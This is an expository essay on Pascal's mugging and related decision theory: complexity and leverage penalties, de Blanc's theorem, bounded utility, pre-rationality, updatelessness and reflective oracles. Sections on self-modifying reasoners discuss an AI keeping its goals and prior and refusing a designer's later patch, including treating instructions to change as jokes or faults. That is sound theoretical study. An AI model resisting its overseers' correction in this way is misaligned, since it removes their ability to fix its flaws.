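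The number can be enormous and still have a short description. In a notation that uses arrows for repeated operations, 3↑3 is 3^3, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. The next step, 3↑↑↑3, is a tower of 3s that many layers high, each the exponent of the one below. A small program could calculate it given enough time and memory, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low.

Suppose a prior gives a hypothesis with a K-bit program a weight of 2^-K. A penalty of 332 bits is a factor of about 10^-100, which is enough to offset an offer to save a googol (10^100) lives. If the stranger instead offers to save a googolplex lives, the number is a 1 followed by a googol zeros. A story that takes 2,000 bits to specify has a probability of about 10^-602, which removes only 602 of those zeros from the expected number of lives saved. For complexity alone to offset this offer, the story would need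 more than a googol bits, and 3↑↑↑3 is vastly larger than a googolplex.

Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Pascal's Muggle* that the chance of saving people by paying does not cancel against the chance of killing them by paying, because nothing makes the two chances exactly equal and the stakes magnify any difference. There is also always a larger number with a short description. Expected utility is the sum of each hypothesis's probability times its utility, and if utilities grow faster than probabilities shrink, this sum does not converge.

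In Nick Bostrom's version of Pascal's mugging, the mugger first asks how likely he is to keep his word, then names a prize large enough to make up for the low probability. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that nobody can state this probability before hearing the offer. If the mugger could be running any program, the chance that he pays is like the chance that a random program halts, which no algorithm can compute. But hearing the offer doesn't remove this difficulty, because the reasoner must still predict what an unknown program will do. The objection applies only to priors like the universal prior. Laplace's rule could give a computable forecast based on how many earlier promises strangers had kept.

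### De Blanc's theorem

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc 2007) gives exact conditions under which expected utility fails to converge. An agent can enter any whole number into an unknown environment and receive a whole number back. It has tried some inputs and is considering a new one, k. The theorem has three conditions:

1. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far.
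2. An algorithm can calculate a positive lower bound on each such function's probability from its program. A weight of 2^-n for program n would be enough.
3. The agent's utility for outputs is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as large as some unbounded function that an algorithm can compute.

The expected utility of trying k then does not converge. So under such a prior, a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded.

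The proof uses a relative of the busy beaver numbers. Let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs outputs when given k, ignoring programs that never halt. B exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. An algorithm can convert each program into a hypothesis that fits the results so far and predicts, for input k, an output whose utility is at least as large as the program's output. The second condition therefore gives a computable lower bound on the probabilities of these hypotheses. B exceeds the inverse of that bound infinitely often, so infinitely many hypotheses each contribute at least 1, in absolute value, to the expected utility, and the sum cannot converge.

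In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, De Blanc (2009) extends the result to an agent that interacts with its environment repeatedly and whose utility function depends on what it perceives. He lists several ways to avoid the result, including using a smaller set of hypotheses, an uncomputable utility function or a utility function that depends on more than perceptions. He suggests that the simplest may be to use a bounded utility function.

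A computable prior automatically has a smaller set of hypotheses. By the diagonal argument, it assigns probability zero to some computable function that fits the data, so it violates the first condition and the theorem doesn't apply. But expected utility can still diverge. A computable prior could assign probability 2^-n to a prize of 3^n lives for every n, and the terms of the expected utility, (3/2)^n, would grow without bound.

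In 2007, Yudkowsky also considered a penalty on computation time and memory, similar to the speed priors. If simulating N people takes at least N steps, dividing a hypothesis's weight by its running time cancels the factor of N from the lives at stake. He called this a hack and doubted that explanations needing more computation are less likely. The penalty would also favour the theory that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because simulating a backdrop takes less computation than simulating real galaxies.

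### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson replied to the 2007 essay by suggesting a different penalty. It assigns a low probability to your being the person on whom a large population depends, rather than to the large population itself.

Yudkowsky supports this with a counting argument. Suppose each person's fate depends on at most 10 major decisions, and at most 10 people share responsibility for each decision. In a population of M people, there are then at most 100M cases of one person being responsible for another's fate. Someone responsible for N people accounts for N of these cases, so at most 100M/N people can be in that position. Before you have any evidence about who you are, your chance of being one of them is therefore at most 100/N. He calls this the leverage penalty. Apart from the factor of 100, the penalty divides a hypothesis's probability by the number of people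 you could affect if the hypothesis were true.

With the leverage penalty alone, the expected number of lives saved would still be infinite, because if you gave a probability of 1/N to being able to save N people, for every N, each possibility would add one expected life. Yudkowsky therefore combines it with the penalty on complexity. If a hypothesis has a K-bit program and implies that you can save N people, it gets a probability of about 2^-K / N. It then contributes about N × 2^-K / N = 2^-K expected lives, and these contributions have a finite sum.

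### When evidence can overcome the penalty

Evidence can sometimes overcome the penalty. Yudkowsky supposes, for illustration, that the future could contain 10^80 centuries of life and that its fate depends on the 100 billion humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is around 10^-68. Overcoming that prior takes about 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes send the brain roughly a million bits per second.

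Data supports a hypothesis only to the extent that other hypotheses make the data less likely, so a bit of data is not always a bit of evidence. Here the other hypotheses do make our data less likely because, if we take our experience at face value, only people on Earth early in history have experiences like ours. Looking around a room therefore gives us enough evidence to overcome the prior of 10^-68.

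No amount of experience can do the same for a googolplex people. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex requires about 3.3 googol bits of evidence. If your eyes supply a million bits per second for a century, and each bit has at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error, they can provide at most about 10^17 bits of evidence. Your neurons could also rearrange themselves at random and create the whole experience. The chance of that is small but far greater than one in a googolplex, so hallucination always remains the better explanation.

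In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger tears open the sky, appears in robes of blackness and offers to rearrange the planets. A reasoner with the leverage penalty can come to believe that the mugger has extraordinary powers, but not that giving him $5 will save a googolplex people. Yudkowsky calls this reasoner a "Muggle", after the people without magic in Harry Potter.

Later in the story, a colleague at a physics institute finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. The equations imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. Those people will never exist if we destroy ourselves first, so the equations also imply that we have enormous leverage. The reasoner must therefore reject them, no matter how well they fit the data.

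Hanson's rationale allows a slightly less strange conclusion. Under it, you can believe that the universe contains a googolplex people, but not that you are among the few on whom they all depend. The physicist could accept the equations and conclude that she is not really living on Earth at the start of history. In a population that large, far more people would hallucinate being in her position than would actually be in it.

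The counting argument also applies to a bystander in the alley. Standing next to someone with that much leverage is almost as rare as having it, so the bystander should be as sceptical as the person receiving the offer. A penalty that applied only to that person would let the bystander, who has no leverage, believe the mugger on the same evidence.

### Paying without believing

A reasoner may still pay the mugger without believing him. Suppose the mugger offers to save N = 3↑↑↑3 people for $5, and the reasoner gives his claim a probability of 1/N. The mugger then opens the sky, which is a billion times more likely if his claim is true than if it is false. The probability rises to about 10^9/N, so paying now saves an expected 10^9/N × N = 1 billion lives.

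The answer would be the same if the mugger had offered to save 3↑↑↑4 people, because the size of the promise cancels out and only the strength of the evidence matters. Yudkowsky considers this less foolish than ignoring the evidence in the sky, but he finds the reasoning suspicious because the reasoner hands over the money while almost certain that this will achieve nothing.

This calculation uses only the leverage penalty, but the evidence must also overcome the complexity penalty. If the mugger's story has a complexity of 100 bits, evidence favoring it by a billion to one brings the expected benefit to about 10^-21 lives, which isn't worth $5. About 100 bits of evidence would bring it to one life. The combined penalty therefore makes the reasoner treat the offer like an equally complicated story about saving a single person.

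### Questioning the prior itself

Yudkowsky says he would refuse at first, but if the sky opened he would pay and rethink the prior. If a Bayesian gives a claim a probability of 10^-100 and then sees evidence favouring it by 10^10 to 1, conditionalization raises the probability to about 10^-90. Yudkowsky would instead ask whether the evidence was weaker than it seemed and whether 10^-100 had been a mistake.

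This is reasonable because strong evidence for false claims is rare. If a claim is false, the chance of seeing evidence of at least 10^10 to 1 in its favour is at most 10^-10. Someone who tested one false claim a day would expect to see such evidence about once in ten billion days. If it appears much sooner, an error in the prior is a better explanation than bad luck.

Conditionalization doesn't permit this kind of revision, but Yudkowsky defends such revisions for reasoners who are not logically omniscient. For example, a mathematician might give a theorem a probability of 50%, then see a lemma that makes the proof obvious and give the lemma and theorem together a probability of 90%. The two numbers are inconsistent, since a theorem can't be less probable than the theorem and lemma together, but the change reflects a better understanding of what the axioms imply. Similarly, a reasoner who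 sees the sky open could realize that their assumptions never justified such a small probability.

The mugger can rightly reply that a coherent reasoner's probability for the mugger's claim must be at least the probability of seeing the sky open times the probability the reasoner would give the claim after seeing it. If these are 10^-30 and 1 in 1,000, the claim must already have a probability of at least 10^-33. With 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake, that is easily enough to justify paying at once. A coherent reasoner who maximizes expected lives must therefore either pay before seeing any evidence or keep the probability negligible even after the sky opens.

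Yudkowsky accepts that he is being incoherent. He would revise the prior only if he saw the evidence, not because someone asked him to imagine it. He calls this part of his proposal "formally a tad underspecified", and in a later edit he calls the whole problem "wide-open".

An algorithm would need one rule for deciding when evidence is surprising enough to reopen the prior, and another for choosing the new probability. If it chose 1 in 1,000 for the mugger's claim, the 3↑↑↑3 lives would dominate every later decision, which is what the patch was meant to prevent. The algorithm would also have less of an excuse for incoherence than a person, who may not know how they would react to an open sky. A program can look up its own rule and foresee the result, so the mugger's reply applies to it in full.

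### Should a decision problem change what we believe?

One objection to the leverage penalty is that probabilities should reflect evidence about the world. A sum that fails to converge is a problem for someone making decisions, but it isn't evidence about how many people anyone can affect. Hanson's counting argument partly answers this, because it would be a reason for scepticism even if nobody maximized expected utility.

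The answer is much weaker if the universe is infinite. In a finite population, only a small fraction of people can each be responsible for N others, but *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* points out that in an infinite population everybody could be. *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* adds that an infinite universe might be so uniform that no location is easier to specify than any other. There may then be no natural way to assign its inhabitants probabilities that sum to 1, and so no definite probability of being one of the few with great leverage.

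*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also objects that the penalty would make us start out far too pessimistic about problems such as global warming. If solving such a problem would affect trillions of future people, the prior probability that humanity can do anything about it would be about one in a trillion. This objection is weaker, since 40 bits of evidence are enough to overcome that prior.

The patch also solves only part of the original problem. It lowers the probability that you can affect 3↑↑↑3 people, but not the probability that they exist. If your utility counts everyone's welfare, the expected total still diverges, so you can only compare actions by the difference each would make. Even those differences may diverge if you think your choice settles what everyone who reasons exactly like you will do. If there were 3↑↑↑3 such people, even choosing a sandwich would have stakes as large as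 the mugger's offer.

### Why a total probability of 1 isn't enough

Another objection is that the patch is unnecessary because any coherent prior already contains it. If the probability that exactly N people exist were at least 1/N for every large N, the probabilities would add up to infinity, as the sum of 1/N does. The probability must therefore fall below 1/N, which looks like a leverage penalty.

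The argument shows only that the probability can't be 1/N or more for *every* large N. It can still be far greater than 1/N for infinitely many numbers if they are sparse enough. Suppose a prior gives probability 1/2 to 10 people, 1/4 to 10^10 people, 1/8 to 10^(10^10) people and so on, adding another 10 to the tower each time. The probabilities add up to 1, but the expected number of people is infinite. A prior based on complexity gives more probability to numbers with short descriptions, which are sparse in this way. De Blanc's theorem also assumes an ordinary probability distribution, so normalization can't prevent the divergence.

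### Bounding utility instead

Many critics would leave the prior alone and change the utility function. Suppose the utility of saving n lives is 1 − 2^(-n/10^12). The first trillion lives are worth 1/2, the next trillion 1/4, and no number of lives is worth more than 1. A single life is worth about 7 × 10^-13. If an ordinary charity could save a thousandth of a life with $5, the donation would be worth about 7 × 10^-16. The mugger's offer can't be worth more than the probability that he is honest, so an agent should refuse if that probability is below 7 × 10^-16.

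This lets beliefs respond normally to evidence. If you first give the mugger's claim a probability of 10^-20, evidence favoring it by a billion to one raises that to 10^-11. Paying then makes sense, and with more evidence you could come to believe him outright. You could also accept the dark-energy equations.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* raises two problems with an upper limit on utility. An agent that reached it would find every further action worthless, and it isn't clear where to set the limit. A utility function that approaches its limit without reaching it avoids the first problem, since another life always adds some utility, but not the second. A high limit makes the agent pay muggers who are very unlikely to be honest, while a low one makes it care little about large numbers of lives.

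The function above values certainly saving 10 trillion lives at about 0.99902, and a 99.9% chance of saving a quadrillion at 0.999. The agent would therefore give up the chance to save a hundred times as many people to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of saving no one. Someone who thinks that each life matters equally, however many others there are, will see this as a serious mistake.

Bounding utility also doesn't guarantee that a best choice exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies versions of AIXI with general utility functions and requires those functions to be continuous. Without continuity, an agent may need to act eventually but always do better by waiting one more step. For example, if pressing a button at step t is worth 1 − 1/t and never pressing it is worth nothing, utility never exceeds 1, but there is no best time to press the button.

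### The philosophical debate about dogmatism

Philosophers use "dogmatism" to mean extreme confidence, before seeing any evidence, that nobody will face choices like the mugger's. They usually discuss it alongside a dilemma that Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas described. In it, you hold a ticket that is certain to save one life. You may swap it for a ticket that saves ten times as many lives with 99% of the previous probability, and repeat this as often as you like. Each swap seems well worth making, but after 5,000 of them the chance of saving anyone is only about 10^-22.

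You can accept every swap and conclude that the final ticket is better than the first, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. You can refuse one of the swaps, as bounded utility implies you should, which they call timidity. Or you can deny that preferences are transitive, so that each ticket can be better than the one before it without the final ticket being better than the first.

Dogmatism doesn't refute this argument, because the argument takes the probabilities as given. But dogmatism can avoid the consequences in practice by giving vast stakes such low probabilities that real choices never look like the last few tickets. A dogmatist can still act on small chances when there is evidence for them. In a close election with a million voters, one vote might have about a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, and a dogmatist can think this makes voting worthwhile.

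Another proposal is to ignore small probabilities when making decisions but leave beliefs unchanged. Bradley Monton defended a version in 2019 and named it after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who made a similar suggestion in the eighteenth century. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* illustrates the danger with someone who treats any chance of 1 in 20 or less as zero. This person will roll a 20-sided die that pays a penny on 1 to 19 and costs them a fortune on 20. If they consider each roll separately, they will keep playing, although the chance of ruin over 20 rolls is about 64%. With a smaller cut-off, the same problem arises over a longer game, unless the person applies the cut-off to a whole series of choices at once.

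Dogmatists also need to explain where their confidence comes from. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that it can come from experience. Most actions have modest effects, so we might expect the values of actions to follow a bell curve centred on zero. But such a prior can penalize large values even more heavily than the leverage penalty does. On a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of a value above 40 is less than 10^-349. Experience of ordinary choices only weakly supports such certainty about unusual ones.

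A dogmatist can instead treat the confidence as a starting assumption that needs no evidence, and compare it to Occam's razor. The uniform prior over binary sequences shows that a reasoner without some initial bias learns nothing, and justifying a bias towards simplicity by its past success would be circular. If we accept that bias because we can't learn without it, we could accept a bias against vast stakes because we can't make sensible decisions without it.

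The comparison has limits. Many biases other than Occam's razor would also let us learn, including one that favours simplicity everywhere except for a single complicated exception, so usefulness doesn't determine a unique prior. The leverage penalty also has a greater drawback than the universal prior, which gives every computable pattern enough weight for finite evidence to reveal it. A reasoner with the leverage penalty could live in a world where their choices affect a googolplex people and never be able to find out.

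## Whether a self-modifying reasoner would keep its prior

A reasoner that can rewrite its own program could delete a leverage penalty, or any other patch its designer built in. But it has to judge the change by its current prior, and a Bayesian normally favours a successor with the same prior.

Suppose a reasoner gives each toss of a coin a 90% chance of heads and must choose the forecast that its successor will use. It expects a successor that also says 90% to lose 0.15 bits on nine tosses in ten and 3.32 bits on the other, an average of 0.47 bits. It expects one that says 50% to lose a full bit every time. A reasoner that starts at 50% does the same calculation and reaches the opposite conclusion:

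| Expected loss per toss | Successor says 90% | Successor says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by a reasoner at 90% | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |
| Judged by a reasoner at 50% | 1.74 bits | 1 bit |

Each therefore keeps the forecast it has, whatever the coin's real bias.

The same is true of whole priors. If the reasoner's prior is μ and the successor's is ν, the extra loss the reasoner expects from the switch over n symbols is the sum of μ(x) log₂(μ(x)/ν(x)) over all sequences x of length n. This sum is never negative, and it is zero only if the two priors agree on all those sequences. The result assumes that only forecasts matter. If someone offered the reasoner a million dollars to build a successor that forecasts 50%, it might accept.

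A reasoner can keep its prior and still change its mind, because evidence changes its posterior. Faults in the prior last only if evidence can't correct them, as when the prior assigns probability zero to a true hypothesis.

### Faults that survive self-improvement

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, discusses features of an AI that a designer could set in several ways, and that a self-modifying AI would choose to keep however they were set. His main example is goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't now want anyone killed. For the same reason, an AI that wants only to make paperclips would refuse to give up that goal.

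Yudkowsky contrasts these features with faults such as playing poker badly or misunderstanding general relativity. A self-improving AI has reason to fix those faults because they get in the way of what it already wants, but it has no such reason to replace its prior. He concludes that a fault like vulnerability to Pascal's mugging might not disappear as the AI becomes more capable, whereas a mistaken belief about gravity probably would.

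This also makes it hard for a designer to patch the prior later. A reasoner that started without a leverage penalty would expect the penalty to worsen its forecasts and would refuse to install it, even though it would have kept the penalty if it had started with one.

### Deferring to people about priors

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in a comment to Yudkowsky that such features won't correct themselves. But he thought designers might not have to find the right prior first. They could build a system whose goal is to follow people's judgements about priors, or the judgements people would reach after reflection, and that treats its own prior as temporary. He found this much more promising, partly because a system that defers to people about values would already need the same techniques.

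The temporary prior still governs how the system interprets what people tell it. Suppose they tell it to drop its leverage penalty. If it had assigned zero probability to their wanting this, it will always find another explanation, such as a joke or a faulty microphone. If it had assigned 1%, and the words are a thousand times more likely when people mean them than when they don't, the odds become about 10 to 1 that they do. The prior therefore doesn't have to be fully correct for the system to defer to people, since it can be badly wrong about a googolplex of people and still be good enough to work out what an engineer means by a sentence.

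The system must also value deference as an end in itself. If it assigns heads a 90% probability and cares only about accurate forecasts, it expects switching to 50% on someone's advice to increase its loss by 0.53 bits per toss. It will treat the advice as evidence about the coin, and may reject it. A system with the goal of using whatever prior people would endorse has a reason to switch despite the expected loss, but an AI without that goal would have no reason to acquire it. Under Christiano's approach, designers therefore don't have to find the right prior, but they still have to get this goal right at the start.

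A temporary prior could also do serious damage before anyone replaced it. Christiano was not convinced, because blackmail and Pascal's mugging didn't seem to him to come up for the systems he had in mind, which choose each action by what their users would want. That may hold while users supervise closely, but his reply makes the safety of the temporary prior depend on how people use the system.

### Not knowing what one's prior implies

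A reasoner often can't calculate the losses it should expect. Suppose the next symbol depends on whether a distant digit of π is even, and the reasoner hasn't calculated it. The reasoner forecasts 50% and expects to lose 1 bit. A successor with a faster processor would calculate the digit and lose nothing, so the reasoner prefers that successor, even though it knows the successor's forecast will differ from its own.

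This preference doesn't extend to changes whose direction the reasoner can foresee. The successor is as likely to forecast 0% as 100%, so the average of its possible forecasts is still 50%. If the reasoner expected that average to be 80%, it would already have reason to raise its own forecast. A reasoner can therefore welcome further thought about what its prior implies, as Yudkowsky does when he questions his prior after strange evidence, without accepting a replacement whose forecasts it already disagrees with.

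It is harder to approve a successor whose conclusions one can't predict. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* presents research by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on agents that approve successors much like themselves, which approve similar successors in turn, in a repeating pattern like tiles. The simplest design acts only on proofs, and it runs into a difficulty that they call the Löbian obstacle:

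1. The agent builds a successor only if it can prove that whatever the successor does will serve the goal.
2. The successor acts whenever it proves, from its own axioms, that an action serves the goal.
3. The agent must therefore prove that whatever follows from the successor's axioms is true.
4. By a theorem of Martin Löb, a consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can't prove this about itself in general.

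In this design, an agent can trust a successor with weaker axioms but not an exact copy of itself, so each generation would have to be weaker than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle for agents that reason by proof, but only a very crude extension to agents that reason with probabilities. One difference is that adding premises cannot invalidate a proof, while new evidence can lower a probability. They left open how a self-modifying probabilistic agent should decide which successors to approve. The log-loss calculation does not address this question because it assumes the successor's forecasts are known.

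### Running only an approximation

A reasoner that runs an approximation may have two priors to judge by, the one it endorses and the one it acts on, and they can disagree. The reasoner described earlier endorses the halting prior but runs each program for only a million steps. If program n halts at step two million, the reasoner forecasts 1/3 for another 1, while a successor that ran the program for longer would forecast 2/3. Judged by the reasoner's own forecast, its method has an expected loss of 0.92 bits here and the successor's has 1.25. Under the halting prior, these figures are reversed.

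Whether this reasoner would endorse itself therefore depends on which prior it has. If its prior is the computable one that its forecasts define, running programs for longer can only make things worse, but if it is the halting prior, running them for longer can only help. So a reasoner that regards itself as approximating something better has a reason to change, while another that makes identical forecasts may not.

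Approximation also allows a prior to drift. Suppose the reasoner at 90% could save some memory by using a forecast of 88%. By its present prior, it expects to lose only about 0.003 bits a toss, so it may well agree. Its successor may then accept 86% on the same grounds. Twenty such steps lead to 50%. Each reasoner expects its own step to lose at most about 0.003 bits a toss, and these losses add up to about 0.03, but the original reasoner expects a forecast of 50% to lose 0.53. It would reject the whole series if it foresaw it, yet it can end up abandoning its prior if it judges and approves each step alone.

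### Asking where the prior came from

A reasoner might also lose confidence in its prior after learning how it got that prior. Robin Hanson's blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* gives the example of someone who learns that a probe in their brain randomly changed their prior a few minutes ago. They would probably want to reverse the change.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, turns this thought into a formal condition. In the standard economic model, every agent knows everyone's prior for certain, so nobody can hold probabilities about how the priors arose. Hanson therefore imagines an earlier stage, at which an agent doesn't yet know which priors it and the others will receive. Its beliefs at that stage are its pre-prior, q, which covers every combination of a state of the world and an assignment of priors to agents. He calls agent i pre-rational if, for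 every event E and every assignment p₁, ..., pₙ,

q(E | the agents receive priors p₁, ..., pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

If an agent started with the pre-prior and then learned which prior each agent had received, it should arrive at its own actual prior.

The right-hand side contains only agent i's own prior. So once the agent knows its own prior, it must believe that the other agents' priors give it no further information about E. Its own prior must be informative, though, because the agent must believe that it would have received a different one only if the relevant events had different chances.

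Hanson applies this to two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each must believe that his own prior would have favoured a finite universe only in situations where a finite universe was more likely, and that this is not true of the other's prior. Neither can then attribute the disagreement to ordinary genetic differences, because the same rules of inheritance apply to both men, and a person's chance of inheriting a gene for optimism does not depend on whether the universe suits optimists. Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same prior.

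This conclusion matters because rational Bayesians with a common prior can't knowingly disagree in a predictable direction. If you expect someone's future estimate to be higher than yours and tell them so, they should correct it until you no longer expect it to be higher or lower than yours.

### Replies to Hanson

*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses an example that Wei Dai raised against the pre-rationality condition. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3. Pre-rationality requires the robot's pre-prior to give a later toss a 2/3 chance of heads if the robot received the first prior, and 1/3 if it received the second. The robot must then believe that the programmer's toss was connected with later tosses. If it knows they are independent, no pre-prior can satisfy the condition.

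Dai took the condition to imply that a rational process created the agent. Hanson replied that it only requires agents to consider the information in how they were created. The formula supports Dai's reading, because it applies to every prior the agent might have received. A robot could reasonably think that a careless programmer would have given it absurd beliefs, but the condition requires the robot to endorse those beliefs on the supposition that it received them.

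*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* suggests a more sympathetic reading, based on Hanson's remark that agents can apply the condition after taking in background information about their origins. On this reading, someone who learns that genetic chance made them optimistic should move towards the species average. They can then treat the rest of their prior as well founded.

The robot has no reason to make this correction. Under its prior, the programmer's coin is irrelevant to later tosses, so learning about that coin leaves its forecast at 2/3. By its own calculation, moving to 1/2 would increase its expected log loss by about 0.08 bits a toss. Neither conditionalization nor choosing a successor will make the robot pre-rational.

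A designer can build the missing connection between a belief's origin and its reliability into a prior. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* considers a robot whose beliefs are occasionally altered by cosmic rays. The designer could store each probability in three places and give the robot the belief that any copy differing from the other two is probably damaged. The robot would then repair the damage, and its prior would justify the repair because it already specifies which origins make a belief unreliable.

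Hanson replied to Dai that one new constraint can't be expected to provide a method for becoming fully rational from any starting point. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* compares his paper to John Nash's first account of equilibrium in games, which didn't have to explain how players would reach equilibrium. But it adds that if people kept failing to find any route to pre-rationality, that would count against the idea. Its discussion also contrasts Hanson's view with Yudkowsky's view that a biased origin isn't enough to discredit a prior, because no belief rests on an endless chain of unbiased steps.

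The brain-probe example is persuasive because people already believe that random interference makes beliefs less reliable. Someone who did not believe this could hear Hanson's whole argument and, like the robot, find no reason to change.

### Keeping the prior but not the updating

A reasoner normally wants its successor to have the same prior, but it may not want the successor to update that prior. Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* illustrates this with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. In one version, someone who reliably predicts your choices tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100. If it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicted you would have paid on tails.

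Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $10,000 × 1/2 − $100 × 1/2, or $4,950. After seeing tails, a reasoner that conditionalizes gives heads a probability of zero, so it expects to lose $100 by paying and refuses. It would therefore prefer to rewrite itself before the toss as a reasoner that will pay.

Benson-Tilsen describes this as a change in what the reasoner cares about. Before the toss, it would accept a loss on tails for a gain on heads, but after updating on tails it gives the heads outcome no weight. An *updateless* reasoner avoids the conflict by using a fixed prior to choose a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation. It still responds to what it sees, but it never re-evaluates the policy with updated beliefs.

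The same offer could depend on a remote digit of π instead of a coin. A reasoner that hasn't calculated the digit would want to be the kind that pays, but would refuse once it had calculated it. To be updateless here, it needs a prior that stays fixed as it learns mathematical facts. A logical inductor can't provide one, because its prices come to reflect the facts its traders calculate. We then have no reliable way to work out what it would have believed if a calculation had come out differently.

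Benson-Tilsen calls the missing object a *thin* logical prior. It should be easy enough to compute that refining it adds no new mathematical facts, but it should also predict the consequences of different policies, including policies that use later calculations. The prior may contain some mathematical facts from the start. The reasoner will refuse offers that depend on those facts, and this causes no conflict because its beliefs about them never change.

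A thin prior has to assign some probability to mathematically impossible worlds, and sensible probabilities to what would happen in them. Benson-Tilsen suspects that what counts as sensible may be partly a matter of human judgement.

A simpler alternative is a *small* prior, a finite set of beliefs that the reasoner computes once and uses to choose its next calculations. Those calculations determine what it does after that, and so on. Such a reasoner is probably stable, but only because it does whatever seemed best at one moment. This tells us little about how it will behave later, which is what a designer would want to know.

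### Possibilities the reasoner had not considered

An updateless reasoner depends heavily on its fixed prior, because a hypothesis missing from that prior can never affect its policy. The proposal called "open-minded updatelessness" would let the reasoner revise its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had overlooked, and then follow the policy it would have chosen had it started with the revised prior.

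Such a revision can look very bad by the old prior. Suppose a reasoner that uses Laplace's rule sees 100 alternating symbols, starting with a 1, and only then thinks of the alternating hypothesis. It adds the hypothesis with a weight of 2^-20, as though it had been in the prior all along. Laplace's rule lost 103 bits on those symbols and the new hypothesis lost none, so the odds are now about 2^83 to 1 in favour of alternation. But under Laplace's rule, the next symbol still has a 50% chance of being a 0, and the revised reasoner would lose about 84 bits if it were. The revision therefore raises the expected loss on the next symbol, by the old prior, from 1 bit to 42.

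The reasoner would have had almost no objection to the same change before seeing any symbols. Adding the hypothesis with a weight of 2^-20 and scaling down the rest of the prior can increase its total log loss by at most about 1.4 millionths of a bit on any sequence. The addition looks harmful after the 100 alternating symbols only because the reasoner, judging by its old prior, attributes them to luck.

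A reasoner might be able to agree in advance to a rule for adding hypotheses later. The rule would have to guard against hindsight, because after seeing 100 binary symbols, anyone can invent a hypothesis that predicts exactly those symbols. There are 2^100 such hypotheses, one for each possible sequence. A rule that gave a weight of 2^-20 to whichever one fit would in effect give them a total prior weight of 2^80, when the total can't exceed 1.

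A reasoner can stay within the limit by giving each new hypothesis a weight of 2^-|p|, where |p| is the length of its program on a fixed universal machine with self-delimiting programs. It would then approximate a universal mixture as it added hypotheses. The rule does not define a weight for hypotheses that no program on that machine can express. Revising the prior to include them would need a justification that the old prior could not supply.

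### Reasoners missing from their own hypotheses

To compare possible successors, a reasoner needs hypotheses about a world that contains machines with priors like its own. AIXI, the theoretical agent that plans with an analogue of the universal prior, can consider a world that contains a computable imitation of itself, but not one that contains another AIXI. This is because an algorithm can approximate each of AIXI's hypotheses from below, while AIXI itself is not even limit-computable.

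Making the agent less powerful doesn't usually help, because mixing and planning over a class of hypotheses tends to take more computing power than any hypothesis in the class requires. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response to that belief is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's belief allows for the other's actual strategy. If we add "copy the other player's last move" to the strategies they consider, the best response is no longer one of them.

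Game theorists say a player's prior has a "grain of truth" if it gives positive probability to what the other players actually do. Before 2016, they knew of only small classes of strategies in which rational players could all have such priors about each other.

### How a reflective oracle works

Leike and colleagues solve this problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that can themselves consult it. A question consists of a machine T, an input x and a fraction p, and asks whether T will output 1 on x with probability above p. The oracle must follow these rules:

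- If T outputs 1 with probability above p, the answer is yes.
- If T outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, the answer is no.
- In every other case, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random.

The last rule blocks the diagonal argument. Suppose a machine queries the oracle on whether the machine will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite of the answer. An oracle that always said yes would be wrong, because the machine would always output 0, and one that always said no would be wrong because the machine would always output 1. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the last rule allows a random answer in that case.

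Some machines never produce an output, which leaves part of their probability unassigned, as in a semi-measure. The oracle's answers determine how to assign the rest. A machine can ask about different values of p, find where the answers change from yes to no, and use that value as the probability of a 1. Every machine with access to the oracle then yields a coherent prior. We can list all these machines, and one of them computes a mixture of all the priors, so the mixture is one of its own hypotheses and dominates the others.

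Putnam's argument shows that this is impossible for computable priors. Here, the machine designed to defeat the mixture checks whether the mixture's forecast for a 1 is above 1/2, then writes the symbol the mixture rates less likely. But this machine is also one of the mixture's hypotheses, and suppose it has more than half the weight. If the forecast for a 1 were above 1/2, the machine would certainly write a 0, and its weight alone would push the forecast for a 0 above 1/2, which is a contradiction. The reverse case fails in the same way. The only consistent forecast is exactly 1/2, with the machine choosing its symbol at random.

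Leike and colleagues also show that an agent can use the oracle to choose its actions. The agent asks which of two actions has the higher expected reward, and if the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random. The resulting class of strategies contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for agents that use the mixture. An agent like AIXI that uses these hypotheses instead of AIXI's own can therefore give positive probability to a world containing other agents of its kind.

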